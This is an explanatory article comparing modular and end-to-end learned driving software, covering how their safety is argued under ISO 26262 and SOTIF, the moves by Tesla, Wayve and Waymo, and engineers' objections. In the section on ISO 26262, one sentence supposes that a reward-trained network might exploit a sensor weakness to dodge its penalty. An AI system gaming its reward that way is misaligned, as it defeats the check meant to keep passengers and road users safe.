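# End-to-end learned driving networks and the retreat from part-by-part verification

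## How driving software is divided into parts and how its safety is argued

A self-driving car's software turns readings from cameras, radar and other sensors into steering, braking and acceleration many times a second. For most of the field's history, engineers have built it as a modular pipeline, a chain of separate programs. One program finds the objects around the car, another estimates where they will go, another chooses a path, and the last works the steering and brakes. An end-to-end network is a single learned system that does the same work. Its developers train it as a whole to turn sensor data into a driving path or directly into controls. Companies such as Tesla and the London firm Wayve have moved towards end-to-end networks in recent years. The change matters for safety because engineers used to make the case that a car was safe by arguing about its parts one at a time.

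The importance of the safety argument depends on who is responsible for the driving. SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2 a human must supervise the driving at all times, so if the software misses a pedestrian, the driver is supposed to catch the mistake. A Level 4 system needs no human driver within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its makers intend it to drive. For example, a Level 4 robotaxi might serve only one city and stay parked when it snows.

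### The modular pipeline

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) still describes the modular pipeline as the predominant design. It is easiest to see how such a pipeline works in Autoware, an open-source driving stack whose developers publish the exact format of the messages between modules. A conventional pipeline remains the default in version 2.0.0, according to Autoware's *Architecture 2.0*.

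The chain starts with sensing, which delivers camera images, radar returns and a point cloud from the lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. Perception combines these with a map and the car's own position. Its main output, as Autoware's *Perception* defines it, is a list of objects. Each entry holds a probability that the object exists, a class (such as car, bicycle, pedestrian or animal) with its own probability, a position and speed with their uncertainty, and a shape. Perception also passes on the colour of each traffic light and a grid of the surroundings, in which cells that the sensors cannot see are marked "unknown".

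Prediction then gives each object one or more future paths, each with a confidence score. Autoware runs this step inside perception, while Baidu's Apollo 2.0 has a separate prediction module. Planning uses the objects, lights, map and route to produce a trajectory, which Autoware's *Planning* defines as a sequence of points, each with a position, speed and acceleration. Control compares the trajectory with the car's actual motion and issues a target steering angle, speed and acceleration. In Autoware's *Control component design*, an adapter for each make of vehicle then sets the pedal positions, so the same controller can drive different cars.

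The modules don't have to contain hand-written code, and many of Autoware's perception modules are already neural networks. The pipeline is modular because people chose the messages between the parts and can read them. If the car drives at a pedestrian, an engineer can check the log to see whether the object list contained one. Fixed interfaces also let engineers assure each module separately against its own specification, as Ullrich and colleagues explain, and later replace one module without assuring the entire system again.

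The interfaces have drawbacks. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, notes that a detector typically passes on a box and a class label and drops the rest of the scene, and that an early error such as a misread traffic light spreads to everything downstream. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, add that a perception team may work to improve detection scores that are only weakly related to good driving.

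### End-to-end networks and how they learn

End-to-end driving networks date back to at least 1989, when a system called ALVINN fed a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarser laser range image into a network with 29 hidden units, which output how sharply to turn. Current systems are far larger and usually produce a trajectory, which a conventional controller follows. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* describes the purest form as a single network with no traffic light detection and no lane detection. Any information about lights and lanes exists only as numbers in the network's internal layers. Newer vision-language-action models can also produce written reasoning alongside the trajectory.

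The label "end-to-end" covers more than this pure form. Guan and colleagues apply it to any system trained for the final driving output, including systems that keep recognisable stages. UniAD, an influential research model, still has stages for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, but its designers organised all of them around the planned path. Such a system is called modular end-to-end. Its stages are trained jointly, so training adjusts every stage in response to an error in the driving.

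Most training is by imitation. Developers record human drivers to collect a very large set of pairs, each containing a sensor observation *o* and the action or path *a* that the human took. The network computes an answer π(*o*), and training adjusts its parameters to shrink the average of ‖π(*o*) − *a*‖², the squared distance between the two. Engineers don't write a rule about pedestrians, so if the trained network brakes for them, that is because human drivers braked in similar recordings.

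Plain imitation has known defects. The same view of a junction can call for a left or right turn, so developers also give the network the route. A worse problem is that errors compound. A car that drifts slightly off the human's line reaches positions that are rare in the recordings, where the network's next output is likely to be poorer, which carries the car further off. ChauffeurNet, an imitation-trained driving network, was trained on data with artificial disturbances added so that it had examples of recovery. Imitation also copies bad habits, such as rolling past stop signs.

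Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, normally in simulation. The network drives, a reward function scores each moment (points for progress, a large penalty for a collision), and training adjusts the parameters to raise the expected total score. The useful kind of simulation is closed-loop, meaning that the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. Reinforcement learning needs no human recordings, but it takes a lot of computation. Kapse describes a common compromise of training by imitation first and then refining by reinforcement. Guan and colleagues consider reinforcement learning less dominant than imitation and most useful for teaching the network to recover from its own mistakes.

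Many developers also train the network to produce object boxes or depth estimates. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) credits these auxiliary tasks with improving interpretability and robustness.

### Hazards, integrity levels and the V model

ISO 26262 is the road-vehicle standard for harm caused by malfunctioning electronics and software. It defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". Engineers following the standard first identify hazards, which are ways the vehicle's behaviour could hurt someone, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian. For each hazard they write a safety goal, which states what the vehicle as a whole must do or must never do. They then refine the goal into functional requirements, then into technical requirements on particular components, and finally into requirements on hardware and software. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017)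 lays out this sequence. Traceability is the ability to follow the chain from a hazard to a requirement, to the part that meets it, and to the test of that part. The end product is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Engineers rate each hazard for the severity of the injury it could cause, how often the situation arises, and how well the people involved could still control it. Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A (lowest) to D (highest). The worst rating on all three scales gives D, and each step down on any scale lowers the level by one. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. Every requirement inherits the level of the safety goal it came from, and the level sets how rigorous the work must be. For software error handling, for example, ISO 26262 highly recommends graceful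 degradation at level C and adds independent parallel redundancy at level D (*An Analysis of ISO 26262*, 2017). A team can also split a demanding requirement between two independent subsystems, each at a lower level. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) calls this a critical concept of the standard.

The V model sets the order of work. The left arm of the V runs down from the requirements to the architecture, then to the design of each software unit, with the code at the bottom. The right arm runs up through tests of the units, then of the units joined together, then of the whole system. Each test checks the software against the specification at the same height on the left. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a component meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the finished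 system is fit for its purpose.

ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. But a detector can fail to recognise a man in a dark coat even when the camera works perfectly and the code has no bugs. Standards bodies added SOTIF, short for safety of the intended functionality (ISO 21448), to address such hazards. Under SOTIF, a team looks for triggering conditions, such as darkness or glare, that could make a correctly working system behave dangerously. The team tests known dangerous scenarios, searches for unknown ones, and changes the design until the remaining risk is small enough to accept. Later standards, including ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600, specifically address AI and autonomous vehicles.

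### A worked example: a pedestrian at night

Suppose a Level 4 car is travelling at 60 km/h on an unlit city road when a pedestrian in dark clothes steps off the kerb 50 metres ahead. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) worked through a daylight case in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*. They required detection at 50 metres because they estimated that a car slowing from 60 km/h by about 20 km/h each second needs roughly that distance to stop comfortably. By the usual formula, braking takes only 25 metres, which leaves 25 metres, or 1.5 seconds, for everything that has to happen before braking begins. The night setting and the division of those 1.5 seconds between modules are illustrative.

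The hazard is that the car brakes late or not at all for a pedestrian in its path. Severity gets the worst rating, and so does controllability, since nobody is at the wheel. Pedestrians are common near city roads at night, so the hazard would probably be rated level C or D. The safety goal might read: *the car shall stop before it reaches a pedestrian who enters its lane 50 metres or more ahead, by day or night, at speeds up to 60 km/h.* Each module then gets a requirement and a test.

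| Module | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Return a usable signal from a dark-clothed adult at 50 m under low-beam headlights | Record a dummy on an unlit track and measure the signal |
| Perception | List the pedestrian within 0.5 s, placed to within 50 cm, and miss at most 1 frame in 5 | Run the detector on labelled night recordings kept out of training |
| Prediction | Within 0.1 s, give at least one path into the lane for a pedestrian moving towards it | Replay recorded pedestrian tracks and compare the predictions with what happened |
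| Planning | Within 0.2 s of receiving such a path, return a trajectory that stops short of it | Feed in artificial object lists and check every trajectory |
| Control | Reach the planned braking within 0.3 s and hold it on a damp road | Send braking commands to a real car on a wet track |

The argument joining the lines is mostly arithmetic. The four delays add up to 1.1 seconds, in which the car travels about 18 metres. Braking takes another 25 metres, so the car stops after 43 metres, with 7 to spare. If every module meets its requirement, the car meets the safety goal in this situation. The planning test can use artificial object lists because perception delivers lists in the same format. A full safety case would add lines for malfunctions under ISO 26262, such as a camera cable failing and a second sensor having to take over, and for triggering conditions under SOTIF, such as rain on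 the lens or a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van.

The perception line is the least firm of the five, because a learned detector can meet its requirement only in some percentage of cases. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete safety case for the learned component of a simulated pedestrian-braking system, and their detector could miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Because that rate is tolerable only if the misses do not cluster, they also required that in 99% of five-image sequences the detector miss no pedestrian in more than one image. The system worked only in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, yet its safety case contained 34 items of evidence, including a matrix that traced the requirements on the detector to requirements on its training data. Their ratings also depend heavily on the automation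 level, since they rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable with a driver present, and that rating could not apply to a car without one.

### The same argument for an end-to-end network

If a single network takes in the sensor data and outputs a trajectory, the hazard, the safety goal and the integrity level stay the same, because none of them is defined in terms of software.

| Line of the argument | What it attaches to now |
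|---|---|
| Safety goal: stop before the pedestrian | The whole car, as before |
| Sensing: usable signal at 50 m | The sensors, as before |
| Perception: list the pedestrian within 0.5 s | **No component.** The network produces no object list |
| Prediction: give a path into the lane | **No component.** The network produces no predicted paths |
| Planning: given such a path, return a stopping trajectory | **Half a component.** The trajectory exists, but there is no object list to feed in |
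| Control: reach the planned braking within 0.3 s | The controller, as before; **no component** if the network issues steering and brake commands itself |
| Joining step: the delays add up to 1.1 s | Two terms: 0.8 s for the network and 0.3 s for control |

Engineers can still require that, within 0.8 seconds of the pedestrian stepping out, the network as a whole return a trajectory that stops the car in time. The test has to start from raw sensor data, either on a track or in a simulator that produces realistic night images, and the result is a success rate over the scenes the testers chose. In the pipeline, engineers could test planning on thousands of pedestrian positions without rendering any images.

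Safety requirements can also be traced to the training data. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a learned component's specification as its set of training examples, and adds that this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. A team could require a minimum number of hours of night driving and a minimum number of pedestrians stepping out in dark clothes. That requirement is easy to check, but meeting it does not establish that the network brakes for pedestrians. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) had already noted that some of ISO 26262's process requirements cannot apply to machine-learned software units.

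A modular end-to-end system falls between a pipeline and a single network. It may well produce an object list, which the safety argument can again use as evidence about perception. But the planning stage often works from the learned features used to produce the list, so a correct list is weaker evidence of a correct path than it was in the pipeline. Joint training also adjusts every stage at once, so retraining to fix the planning can change the perception too, and the team has to run the perception tests again.

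## How Tesla, Wayve and others replaced the parts with learned networks

For more than thirty years after ALVINN, networks that drove directly from camera images stayed mostly in research. Tesla put one into customers' cars in 2024, and many other developers now train at least part of their software end to end. Some have replaced more of the old structure than others, and some publish so little that outsiders have to guess how much of it remains.

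### Two forerunners

Pomerleau (1989) trained the ALVINN network on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, because it would have been hard to collect real pictures with enough variety. The network steered a converted Chevrolet van along a 400-metre path through the woods of a university campus, in sunshine, at half a metre per second, which is slower than walking pace. A conventional program at the same university drove the course twice as fast with similar accuracy. But the network trained in half an hour, while Pomerleau's colleagues had taken many months to write and tune conventional programs that reached a similar level. Forks in the road were a known weakness, because the network's output often swung between the two branches.

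The chip company Nvidia revived the idea in 2016 with far more data and computing power. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) recorded about 72 hours of human driving and trained a network with 250,000 parameters to turn the view from one camera into a steering command, its only output. They wanted to avoid writing "if, then, else" rules about lane markings, guard rails and other cars. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. Their simulator tests counted six seconds for each human takeover, and at that rate 98% means a takeover about every five minutes.

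Bojarski and colleagues also noted that no one could clearly distinguish the layers that recognised the road from those that controlled the steering. They listed methods for verifying the network's robustness as future work. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), the company's later account of the project, includes whether an end-to-end approach can scale to production among the questions behind it.

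### Wayve's AV2.0

Alex Kendall co-founded Wayve in 2017, the year he finished his doctorate at Cambridge, according to *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted in Claims Journal. Four years later the company set out its plan in a position paper, *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke, E and colleagues, 2021). The paper gave the name AV1.0 to the pipeline that the industry had inherited from the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 contest for driverless cars run by a US defence agency, and AV2.0 to the learned driver that Wayve wanted to build instead.

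Hawke and colleagues thought that sensing, perception and control were mature enough, and that the problems lay in prediction, planning and the hand-designed scene descriptions passed between layers of the pipeline. AV2.0 therefore moves all three into one network. They still kept conventional control methods for following the trajectory, and they proposed separate, interpretable safety methods, each for a specific kind of failure. They also wanted a measure of the network's uncertainty, so that a simpler system could take over and stop the car when no clear decision existed. The paper reports no driving results and leaves open how a developer could quickly revalidate the network after changing it.

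### Tesla's version 12

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, is a Level 2 system in customers' cars, despite its name. In late August 2023 the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, live-streamed a drive through Palo Alto in a car running version 12. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reported Musk's statement that version 11 contained over 300,000 lines of C++ code and that version 12 had "basically none of that". Musk said version 12 lacked the explicit code that version 11 had for roundabouts, speed bumps, cyclists and stop signs. The network had learned to drive from video recorded by Tesla's cars.

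The car made two mistakes during the drive. At one stop sign it slowed but rolled over the painted line. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of the software team, said that only 0.5% of human drivers stop at stop signs, and Musk said Tesla had trained the network specially to obey them because regulators insisted. At another junction the car almost ran a red light, and Musk had to intervene.

Tesla released version 12 to customers in early 2024, at first for city streets. Motorway driving moved to the network only at the end of September 2024, according to *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving* (Hetzner, 2025). So for several months the same car could drive by a learned network in town and by hand-written instructions on the motorway. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes version 12 as a turning point because it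 signalled to many other developers that end-to-end designs were commercially credible.

Elluswamy explained the change at a conference in 2025. He said Tesla had preferred explicit modules because they were much easier to debug, but had found it "really difficult" to write human values down as code. *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, quotes these remarks.

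### Waymo, Nvidia and the carmakers

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, also moved to end-to-end training but kept separate modules. In 2024 its researchers published EMMA, a research prototype built on Google's Gemini. EMMA turns raw camera data directly into a planned path, and it can also identify objects and describe the road. The researchers wrote that it reasoned poorly about space and needed too much computation to run in real cars.

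In late 2025 Waymo described the software in its commercial fleet, which has three large modules. Understanding AI explains them as follows:

- A **sensor fusion encoder** combines camera and lidar data and quickly breaks the scene into objects.
- A **driving vision-language model**, trained using Gemini, interprets rare and complicated scenes, such as a police officer waving traffic around a crash.
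- A **world decoder** takes the output of the other two and chooses what the car should do.

Waymo trains the three together, which makes the fleet's software a modular end-to-end system. Waymo researcher Dragomir Anguelov said the company had learned to prefer a few large components, and that the field had not agreed on whether to use only one. Waymo keeps hand-written rules and maps, and it told Reuters in 2026 that end-to-end models alone cannot guarantee safety at scale.

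Nvidia returned to the field in early 2026 with tools for other developers. Nebot and Berrio Perez list a model that simulates driving scenes, a large dataset for evaluation and an open-source driving agent. The agent is a vision-language-action model from the Alpamayo family. Mercedes-Benz is working with Nvidia on supervised driving. The electric-car maker Rivian, which has a joint venture with Volkswagen, plans to train "large driving models" on data from its own cars. In China, XPeng and Li Auto both brought end-to-end systems to customers in 2024.

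### How far each company has gone

The table runs from a hand-written planner at the top to a single network at the bottom.

| Degree | System and date | What the placement rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written planner | Tesla version 11, until 2024 | Musk's description (Kothari) |
| Recognisable stages, trained jointly | UniAD, 2023, research only | Published design (Chen and colleagues) |
| Three large modules, trained jointly, plus rules and maps | Waymo's commercial fleet, 2025–2026 | Waymo's own account (Understanding AI; Claims Journal) |
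| One network for the path, with conventional control and separate safety methods | Wayve, 2021 | Wayve's plan, not a description of its current cars (Hawke and colleagues) |
| One vision-language model that outputs a path | Waymo's EMMA, 2024, research only | Published paper (Understanding AI) |
| The same, with written reasoning | Nvidia's Alpamayo, 2026 | Open-source release (Nebot and Berrio Perez) |
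| One network from camera to steering | Nvidia's steering network, 2016, research only | Published paper (Bojarski and colleagues) |
| One network from cameras to all controls | Tesla version 12, 2024 | Tesla's statements; internals unpublished (Kothari; Nebot and Berrio Perez) |

Tesla's place in the bottom row is the least certain. Musk's statement was about hand-written code, and a system with almost none can still contain several learned stages, as do some of the systems surveyed in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023). It is therefore unclear from Tesla's public statements whether version 12 has an object list that a safety argument could use. The same is true of later versions. Nebot and Berrio Perez say only that Tesla's latest software "potentially" combines several models.

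Understanding AI suspects that both Tesla and Wayve play down the modularity of their systems, since part of their appeal to investors is that they differ radically from Waymo. This is a guess, but Wayve's own material gives it some support. Its architecture diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", and a 2024 post described an "emergency reflex" that could draw on additional kinds of sensor. Wayve has also told Reuters that its software produces a safety map of the surrounding traffic and identifies safe paths. None of this shows whether engineers can test the safety component separately from the rest.

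Waymo has named its three modules and said what each one does, but outsiders also have to guess at the finer details of its system. The newsletter infers from a 2024 Waymo research paper that the encoder describes each object with a list of numbers whose meaning the network learns, instead of human-chosen entries such as vehicle type and speed. If that is right, engineers can still check whether the encoder found a pedestrian, but they can no longer read everything it passes on about her.

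### Commercial reasons

The technical case for a single network is that training can improve the whole task at once. Cost and speed were also reasons for companies to use one.

One reason for the change was to reduce labelling. To train a conventional detector, people have to mark the pedestrians, cars and signs in a very large number of images. Imitation learning doesn't need these labels. Nvidia's 2016 car, for example, recorded the steering angle from its internal data network. Nebot and Berrio Perez add that developers can also learn from the moments when a supervising driver takes over, without paying anyone to label every frame. The saving is only partial, since many developers still train their networks to produce object boxes as well.

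The second was code. Engineers can spend years writing rules for rare situations, and the rules then need maintenance. Removing them does not make development cheap, because much of the cost moves to choosing recordings and running computers. At the 2023 demonstration, Musk said that the approach needs a great deal of training data and millions of dollars' worth of computing hardware, and that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve the driving.

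The advantage Wayve emphasizes most is faster entry to new cities. A developer that relies on high-definition maps must survey the roads before opening a service, and may have to write code for local quirks. Wayve does not use such maps. *Driving Change* (Fabris, 2025), a presentation by a Wayve vice-president, reported hands-off driving in 90 major cities within three months. Some, including Varese in Italy and Minato in Japan, were not in the training data. By July 2026 the company reported hundreds of cities.

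These were test drives, which are a much smaller achievement than running a driverless service in a new city. Understanding AI considers Waymo's system capable of generalising to new cities too. Tesla also uses an end-to-end network, but it still opens its driverless service one bounded area at a time. So far the advantage is clearest at Level 2, where a human driver can handle what the system cannot.

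The fourth reason is that carmakers can buy such a system. Wayve designs its software to work with many kinds of sensor and chip so that it can license the same product to different manufacturers. Tesla's cars are far cheaper to equip than Waymo's, but that saving comes from using only cameras rather than from end-to-end training.

### What was on the road by December 2026

Tesla started a robotaxi pilot in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with a safety monitor in the passenger seat. On 3 September 2026 it added the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals. Passengers can press a stop button to make the car pull over when it is safe. Tesla had 420 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas the evening before the launch, including 45 Cybercabs, according to Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026). The federal road-safety regulator said on launch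 day that it was in contact with the company and evaluating the situation.

The Cybercab reached Dallas in November. In six other cities in Texas and Florida, Tesla's robotaxis are ordinary Model Y cars, and those in the San Francisco Bay Area have supervising drivers because of California's rules (Kothari, *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*). On 3 December, Musk told shareholders that Tesla would sell "a few" Cybercabs to the public that month, although it had not finished all the software that a privately owned one needs (Levin, *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*).

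Tesla's driverless operation is still much smaller than that of Waymo, which was selling rides to the public in about a dozen cities by July 2026. When the Cybercab launched, Tesla's robotaxis had driven about a million miles without supervision, and TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reported that Waymo was 200 million miles ahead.

Wayve's public rides still have a licensed driver behind the wheel, ready to intervene. Wayve and Uber began offering the rides in London on the same day as the Cybercab launch, using electric Ford Mustang Mach-E cars that travel anywhere in the city except the airports (Wayve, 2026). Transport for London approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial, according to *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026). Customers can switch to a conventional ride before the car arrives.

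On 22 September Wayve signed a production agreement with Mercedes-Benz, its third such deal for consumer cars in nine months, according to *Mercedes to bring Wayve AI Driver to consumer vehicles* (Musa, 2026). Within two years Mercedes plans to sell cars in which Wayve's software drives from one address to another, in cities and on motorways, while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. Mercedes already sells a system, Drive Pilot, that lets the driver look away. It works only at speeds up to 95 km/h, in the right-hand lane of a motorway, behind another vehicle and above 4 °C, according to *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars* (Popa, 2026).

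Nissan plans to put Wayve's system in its Elgrand van in Japan during the year ending March 2028. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, calls the system the "most advanced", but his team is still assessing its safety because, he says, it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions".

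## The case that safety engineering needs separate parts

Safety engineers are familiar with Akashi's difficulty, and some draw a firmer conclusion from it than Nissan has. They think driving software needs separate parts, each with a job that people can state and check. Their claim is mainly about evidence, so someone can agree with it and still accept that end-to-end networks drive well.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, calls end-to-end learning "dangerous for safety" in Junko Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* (2025). He grants that it takes "a lot less work to get the first 90% working" and sees why carmakers find it "seductive". Some companies that use end-to-end training share part of this worry. Waymo (2026) wrote, "You can't build trust with a black box." *Methods and Tools for the Engineering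 and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues), the report of a 2024 seminar that Koopman helped to organise, calls it "widely accepted" that AI disrupts the methods of safety engineering.

### Where learned software breaks ISO 26262

Rick Salay, Rodrigo Queiroz and Krzysztof Czarnecki, of the University of Waterloo in Canada, worked out the argument in detail in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* in 2017, a year after Nvidia's steering experiment. They went through the standard's ten parts and found five areas where a learned component would need different treatment from a programmed one.

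| Area | What learning changes | Their advice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying hazards | Drivers may overrate a clever system and stop watching the road, although nothing has malfunctioned | Widen the definition of a hazard beyond malfunctions |
| Faults and failure modes | Faults can lie in the training data, the learning algorithm or the network's layout | Require tools that look for these faults |
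| Training sets | Examples stand in for a specification, and they are always incomplete | Require partial specifications, rules for the data and fault tolerance |
| Level of use | A network can replace the whole architecture, as well as a single component | Allow learning only inside components |
| Required techniques | Many prescribed techniques presuppose hand-written code | Prescribe the purpose of each technique instead of its details |

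Some of the new hazards have no close counterpart in ordinary code. For example, a network that learns from rewards might learn to exploit a weakness in the car's sensors to avoid the penalty for driving too close to other cars.

For end-to-end driving, the level at which machine learning is used in the software matters most. ISO 26262 treats software as an architecture made of units. This division lets a human assessor understand a complex system piece by piece, and it lets engineers prove things about the pieces and combine the proofs. The standard also restricts the size of components and calls for each to do one coherent job. Using Nvidia's steering network as their example, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki concluded that in an end-to-end system the unit level "no longer exists".

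The three engineers had considered the objection that the units are still inside the network and researchers only have to find them. They wrote that any structure researchers find there is "emergent in the training process and unstable" and "can change arbitrarily" when developers retrain the network on slightly different data. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps until the error stops falling, and it can stop at many different parameter values. Two networks with different values may drive almost alike and still work differently inside.

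Suppose an engineer shows that one group of neurons responds to pedestrians and that braking depends on it. That finding holds for one version of the network. After the next retraining, the engineer has to look again and may find no such group. The layers that developers design do not help much either, because the same layers could serve almost any function, depending on training. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki reasoned from how training works and ran no experiment, so they did not establish how much structure survives a typical update.

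They counted 75 techniques in the software part of the standard. Of these, 34 apply to individual units, and about 40% of those 34 do not apply to a learned component at all. One example is the rule against using the same variable name for several purposes, which has no meaning for a network. Other techniques need adaptation, such as the walk-through, in which engineers read the code together. Tests at the extremes of the input range work unchanged, because they check only the component's inputs and outputs. Fault injection also works, since engineers can break connections or change weights at random. But most of the highly recommended techniques that still apply are for the lower integrity levels, where less is at stake.

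For their 40% figure, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki assumed that learning stays inside the units and ordinary code connects them, which is a milder case than end-to-end driving. An end-to-end network has no units for the 34 techniques and no conventional architecture for the other 41. Engineers can still run closed-box tests on the whole network, but the three researchers concluded that end-to-end learning "limits the use of most techniques for system safety". They added that in some cases it needs exponentially more training data than a system with a programmed architecture. They recommended that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only at the component level.

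This advice is stricter than the rest of their paper. Where a coding rule doesn't fit a network, they would change the standard, but where an end-to-end design doesn't fit the standard, they would rule out the design. A supporter of end-to-end driving could fairly ask why the standard shouldn't change in both cases. The best answer is that engineers can replace a rule about variable names with another way to make software clear. Dividing the software into parts is what lets people follow a complex system at all, and the paper names no substitute for it.

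A follow-up report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018), separates two obstacles: there is no specification, and people cannot interpret the trained network. This time the authors counted 83 methods in the standard, weighting each method 1 if the standard recommends it and 2 if it highly recommends it. They calculated what share of the total weight belongs to methods that remain usable, averaged over the four integrity levels.

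| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

The second row fits an end-to-end network more closely. Engineers can state what the car must do, such as stop before the pedestrian, but they cannot read how the network does it. They can still use nearly all the testing methods, but only about a quarter of the verification methods. On this view, a safety case for an end-to-end car has to rest mostly on testing. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) similarly describes current practice as "a test-and-patch cycle" whose results operators gather into a safety case.

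### Failure analysis on an end-to-end design

ISO 26262 also requires engineers to work out how faults could lead to harm, and two methods are standard. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list how each component could fail and what would follow. They rate each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiply the three ratings to get a risk score. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it, which also identifies any single failure that could cause it alone.

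Five Nvidia engineers tried both methods on an end-to-end design in *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025). Nvidia supplies tools for end-to-end driving, so the engineers had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty. The design existed only on paper and combined GAIA-2, a Wayve model that generates driving video, with GenAD, a research model that predicts both video and a driving path. An encoder compresses the camera images into an internal code. A "denoiser" refines that code step by step into a forecast of the scene, and a small planning network turns the forecast into a path.

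They found that neither method fits such a design, for three reasons:

- **Failure by degrees.** The methods expect a component either to work or to fail, but a network's internal code can be slightly wrong in many ways at once.
- **No clear chain of causes.** The methods trace one event to the next, and Pitale and colleagues see no such chain among millions of interacting parameters.
- **Changing behaviour.** The methods assume stable behaviour, while a network's response depends on the surroundings and on what came before.

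In a traditional fault tree, the entire network becomes a single node. Analysts can then trace a collision with a pedestrian only to a bad path produced by the network, which is hardly more than restating the hazard. This also explains an apparent conflict with the 2017 paper, in which Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki thought existing failure analysis would carry over because a learned component fails like any other, by giving a wrong output for some input. That observation is useful when the component is one of many, but it explains very little when a single network does all the driving.

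Pitale and colleagues made the methods usable again by giving each block of the network its own entries, which requires access to the network's internal architecture. They also listed AI failure modes and matched each one to a traditional prompt, such as "incorrect value" or "missing value". A hallucination, such as a phantom pedestrian on a motorway, counts as an incorrect value. Outdated training data counts as a missing value because it may not include newer objects such as e-scooters.

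A denoiser received one of the two highest scores because storing its numbers at reduced precision, which saves computing power, could make it produce imaginary obstacles. The engineers rated this 9 for severity, 7 for likelihood and 4 for detection, which multiply to a score of 252. They then added a policy monitor that estimates how uncertain the network is, a safety evaluator that rejects paths that break physical rules, and an arbitrator that chooses among the plans that pass both. With the monitor in place, they lowered the detection rating from 4 to 1, which reduced the score to 63.

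That improvement is weak evidence, because every rating was an expert judgement and no experiment showed that the monitor would catch the failure. Severity and likelihood did not change. The study's method gives better support for separate parts, because the analysis yielded little until the engineers divided the network, and most of their remedies for failures on the road were further components. However, the blocks they analysed are stages of computation. A denoiser has no job as clear as "list the pedestrians", so it is hard to write a safety requirement that it either meets or fails.

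*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method. It treats the system as a control loop and looks for unsafe commands instead of broken components. The usual version of this method also treats the whole network as one controller. Kou and colleagues avoided this by studying a modular end-to-end system for motorway driving, which has separate stages for perception, navigation, and prediction and planning. But only three of the 14 unsafe actions in their published selection concern the training of one of these stages. Others concern training scenes without the glare at tunnel exits, or a final check that misses a conflict in dense traffic. A team could look for those problems around a single network too, so a fair amount of hazard analysis can be done without separate internal parts.

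Redundancy is harder to recover. Kirchner and colleagues propose to recreate the standard's independent subsystems inside one network by giving each kind of sensor its own encoder, so that the lidar branch still works when the camera image degrades. They leave verifying the branches' independence to future work. The implementation they outline combines the lidar data with the camera image before either reaches the main encoder, which makes independence harder to argue.

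### Interpretability and shortcuts

Koopman objects that with machine learning "you have no idea what you're looking at", so the system needs a layer in the middle where people can "wiretap" what passes through it. In a modular pipeline, the object list is that layer. He adds that a robotaxi with an end-to-end network is "a completely different vehicle", so its maker's earlier safety data does not carry over.

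Mauricio Muñoz, a senior research engineer at AI Sweden, says end-to-end systems free developers from coordinating subsystems but are harder to interpret and verify. Finding where something went wrong becomes "just short of impossible", he told Yoshida. He also makes the stronger claim that end-to-end systems are "simply prone to more malfunctions" because they give the network more opportunities to learn shortcuts.

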